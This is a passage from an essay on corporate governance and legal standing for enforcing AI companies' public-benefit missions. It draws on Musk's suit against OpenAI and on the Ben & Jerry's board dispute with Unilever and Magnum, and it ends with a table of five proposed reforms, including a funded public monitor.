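Musk's case is the best evidence that a private plaintiff can achieve something officials do not. Although he lost, his lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes and questioned OpenAI's leaders under oath in public.

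The case also shows the danger of letting more people sue. California refused to let Musk sue in its name partly because relators should have no personal stake, and he owned a competitor. A rival can benefit even from a suit it loses, because the defendant's executives spend months preparing to testify and investors may hold back until the verdict. A rival can also settle for its own benefit. If Meta had standing to enforce OpenAI's mission, it could drop a strong case in return for a cheap license to OpenAI's models, and the public would get nothing.

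But a rule against self-interested plaintiffs would exclude most of the people who can afford to sue. A suit on the scale of Musk's costs many millions of dollars, which few safety charities have. Limiting what a self-interested plaintiff can win would be better. A court could send any money to the charity, ask for the attorney general's view before approving a settlement, and refuse orders that mainly help a competitor. A rival would still have some reason to expose real wrongdoing, but much less to gain from a weak case.

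### Would the gains exceed the costs?

Nobody has measured the costs or benefits of letting more people sue to enforce an AI company's mission. Some of the costs are easy to predict. A charity pays for its defense with money meant for its purpose. Directors who expect a lawsuit whatever they decide may choose the option they can best justify in writing.

Letting more people sue might also lead companies to promise less. If the words "benefits all of humanity" let thousands of strangers sue, a sensible lawyer would tell a new AI company to leave the phrase out. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own companies, did not install mission guardians at either one. They may have had reasons unrelated to lawsuits, but founders can start companies without such guardians.

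Competition reduces the gains from letting more people sue. Suppose a court stopped Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model and Google released a similar one a month later. Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the public would be hardly any safer. Fried and Reiter make this point about mission guardians, and it applies equally to lawsuits. A court order would achieve more if the company were far ahead of its competitors, or if the danger came from something only that company did, such as running its tests with poor security.

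These objections are strong against letting any member of the public sue, but fairly weak against letting a few more people sue. California has let directors sue over charitable trusts since *Holt* in 1964, and there is no sign that this has overwhelmed its charities with lawsuits.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

A company can also protect its mission by giving some of its directors the power to defend it. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tried this for longer than any AI company.

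Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of its brand. When the conglomerate Unilever bought it in 2000, the parties agreed on an 11-seat board with nine independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled the finances and operations. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, later said the board was permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

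For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the board objected.

The open conflict between Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever began on July 19, 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had decided this against Unilever's wishes. At least six US states then told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee, Avi Zinger, permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territories.

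The board sued the next month to block the transfer. Judge Andrew Carter refused an injunction in August 2022 because the harm the board feared was "too speculative", Food Dive reported. Because he found no irreparable harm, he did not consider the board's other arguments, according to the order quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry’s Request to Stop Unilever’s Already-Consummated Sale*. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, provide $5 million for human rights groups and buy from Palestinian almond farmers.

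They soon fought over the settlement. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund them. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with the board. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

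In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for the Ben & Jerry's board that counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the two who stayed had links to the owner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

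### Could the board go to court?

Ben & Jerry's had signed the 2000 merger agreement with Unilever but its independent directors had not, so the directors sued in the company's name. They argued that the brand's "custodians" must be able to defend it, because otherwise only Unilever, or a chief executive whom Unilever could dismiss, could enforce the agreement against Unilever. The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that a charity the company had funded also won permission to join the case.

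Judge Kevin Castel rejected the directors' argument on August 21, 2026. He accepted that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But the agreement listed the directors' powers "exhaustively", and suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's was not among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Judge Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The former directors can still challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board. They can also sue on their own behalf over the $2.5 million for charities and the $2 million for almond farmers that Unilever allegedly failed to pay. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

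Days later the company named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Mittal has also filed a separate defamation suit (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026), and the companies want it dismissed. In September Magnum called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026). No trial on the surviving claims had been reported by then.

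The 2000 agreement gave the directors a job but did not clearly give them the right to sue over it. A company that wants its guardians to last should state that they may sue in its name and say who pays their lawyers. It should also stop a future owner from changing who is eligible to serve. Anthropic's trust is better off in one respect, because it owns stock and so can use Delaware's fast procedure for disputes over who is a director.

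### Do guardians need an investors' override?

Fried and Reiter think the main problem at Ben & Jerry's was that its guardians had too much power. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but there is no agreed measure of social benefit for rewarding guardians. Guardians who choose their own successors also answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians may take drastic steps that hurt both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". Critics usually expect guardians like these to give in to investors instead.

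Fried and Reiter see this at two companies. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream, but Zinger can now sell it indefinitely. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but he returned and several safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design, in which a large enough majority of investors could remove the trustees. Fried told Gioino that guardians would "back off" if investors strongly disliked their plans.

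Three companies are a very small sample, and only two of them had a crisis. Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk because the charities that control them depend on their profits, and Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia because neither has outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave a theory of AI governance that relies heavily on evidence from an ice cream company whose arrangement worked for two decades. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

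The harm to investors is hard to measure too. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results in that period. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things could have moved the share price.

Another explanation for the setbacks to the mission is that the boards had too little power to win the fights they could start. Ben & Jerry's board failed because Unilever overrode it and no court stopped the transfer. A federal judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. OpenAI's board failed because the staff could leave for Microsoft.

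Investors are most likely to use an override to remove guardians when the public needs them. If Anthropic's trustees wanted to delay a dangerous model that would earn $10 billion, investors would have that much to gain by removing them. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they do not know whether society benefits from OpenAI's investors lacking one. Their paper is therefore more convincing as advice to investors than as advice to the public. It also predates Anthropic's listing, which probably made such an override less likely.

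Fried and Reiter's paper is a weaker argument against letting more people sue, because a plaintiff has to persuade a judge after the other side has replied, whereas OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in an afternoon. If Ben & Jerry's directors had needed a court order to end sales in the West Bank, Unilever could have argued, as Fried and Reiter do, that the company's historical mission was about matters such as sustainable farming, and that argument might well have won.

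### Five possible reforms

| Reform | Effect at OpenAI | Effect at Anthropic | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider use of relators | A critic with no financial stake might have sued over the December 2024 plan | Almost none, because no charity controls it | The attorney general can still refuse or end the suit |
| A named enforcer in the charter | An outside group could sue when the Foundation's directors would not | An outside group could sue trustees who neglected the mission | The company chooses its own enforcer |
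| Settlor standing by statute | Musk's standing would have been more secure, but he would still have sued too late | None | It helps only people who gave property in trust |
| A lower ownership threshold | Employees and smaller investors could sue over the balancing duty | Little, since $2 million of stock is now enough | Directors keep their legal protection |
| A funded public monitor | An outsider might have seen the warning before the attack on Hugging Face | The public could learn what the trustees knew | The company may influence a monitor it pays for |

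California could use relators more widely without a new law. Bonta could announce that he will normally give permission to sue to groups that have relevant expertise, no financial stake and enough money to finish a case. Even under that policy, he would probably have refused permission in early 2025, because a second lawsuit could have disrupted his talks with OpenAI. Relators would be more useful now. For example, one could ask a court whether the Foundation has enough staff to oversee the PBC, a question Not For Private Gain has raised but cannot take to court.

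OpenAI's Foundation could sign a contract letting a university or a safety charity enforce the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Anthropic could add a similar group to the list of people who can enforce its trust. Delaware's ownership threshold would still keep that group from suing over the balancing duty, but a separate contract containing safety promises would avoid the problem. Either group would also need a guaranteed budget and a term that the company could not cut short, as Magnum did.

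**Settlor standing.** A statute like the Uniform Trust Code's, which lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, would settle a question whose answer a federal judge could only predict in Musk's case. If the legislature had also given settlors the ten years that California's attorney general has to sue, Musk's August 2024 suit over the 2019 changes would have been in time, unless the court found his delay unreasonable. A judge or jury would then have had to decide whether the donations to OpenAI created a trust. But the longer deadline would leave employees and investors unsure for a decade whether a court might undo a deal they had relied on.

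Delaware could extend the $2 million alternative to private companies, which would cut the stake needed to sue OpenAI's PBC from about $17 billion to $2 million. But in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery threw out a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC whose lenders had gained control of it. The stockholders lost because they could not overcome the directors' protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). A lower threshold would let more people bring cases that fail for the same reason.

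Of the possible reforms, **a funded monitor** would probably help most, because outsiders rarely know enough to bring a good case. The attorney general would appoint a small office of lawyers and engineers, and the company would pay for it. The office could read safety test results and committee minutes, publish a report each year, and refer possible breaches to the attorney general. If the attorney general did nothing for 60 days, the office could sue. A budget of $20 million a year would equal 0.01% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

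To keep the monitor independent, the attorney general should set its budget several years ahead and be the only one who can dismiss it. OpenAI could accept a monitor through an amendment to its agreement with California. Anthropic has no such agreement, so it would have to accept one voluntarily unless a legislature required it. The same law could cover Google and Meta, but it would first have to give those companies a duty that the monitor could check, since neither has promised to put humanity first.
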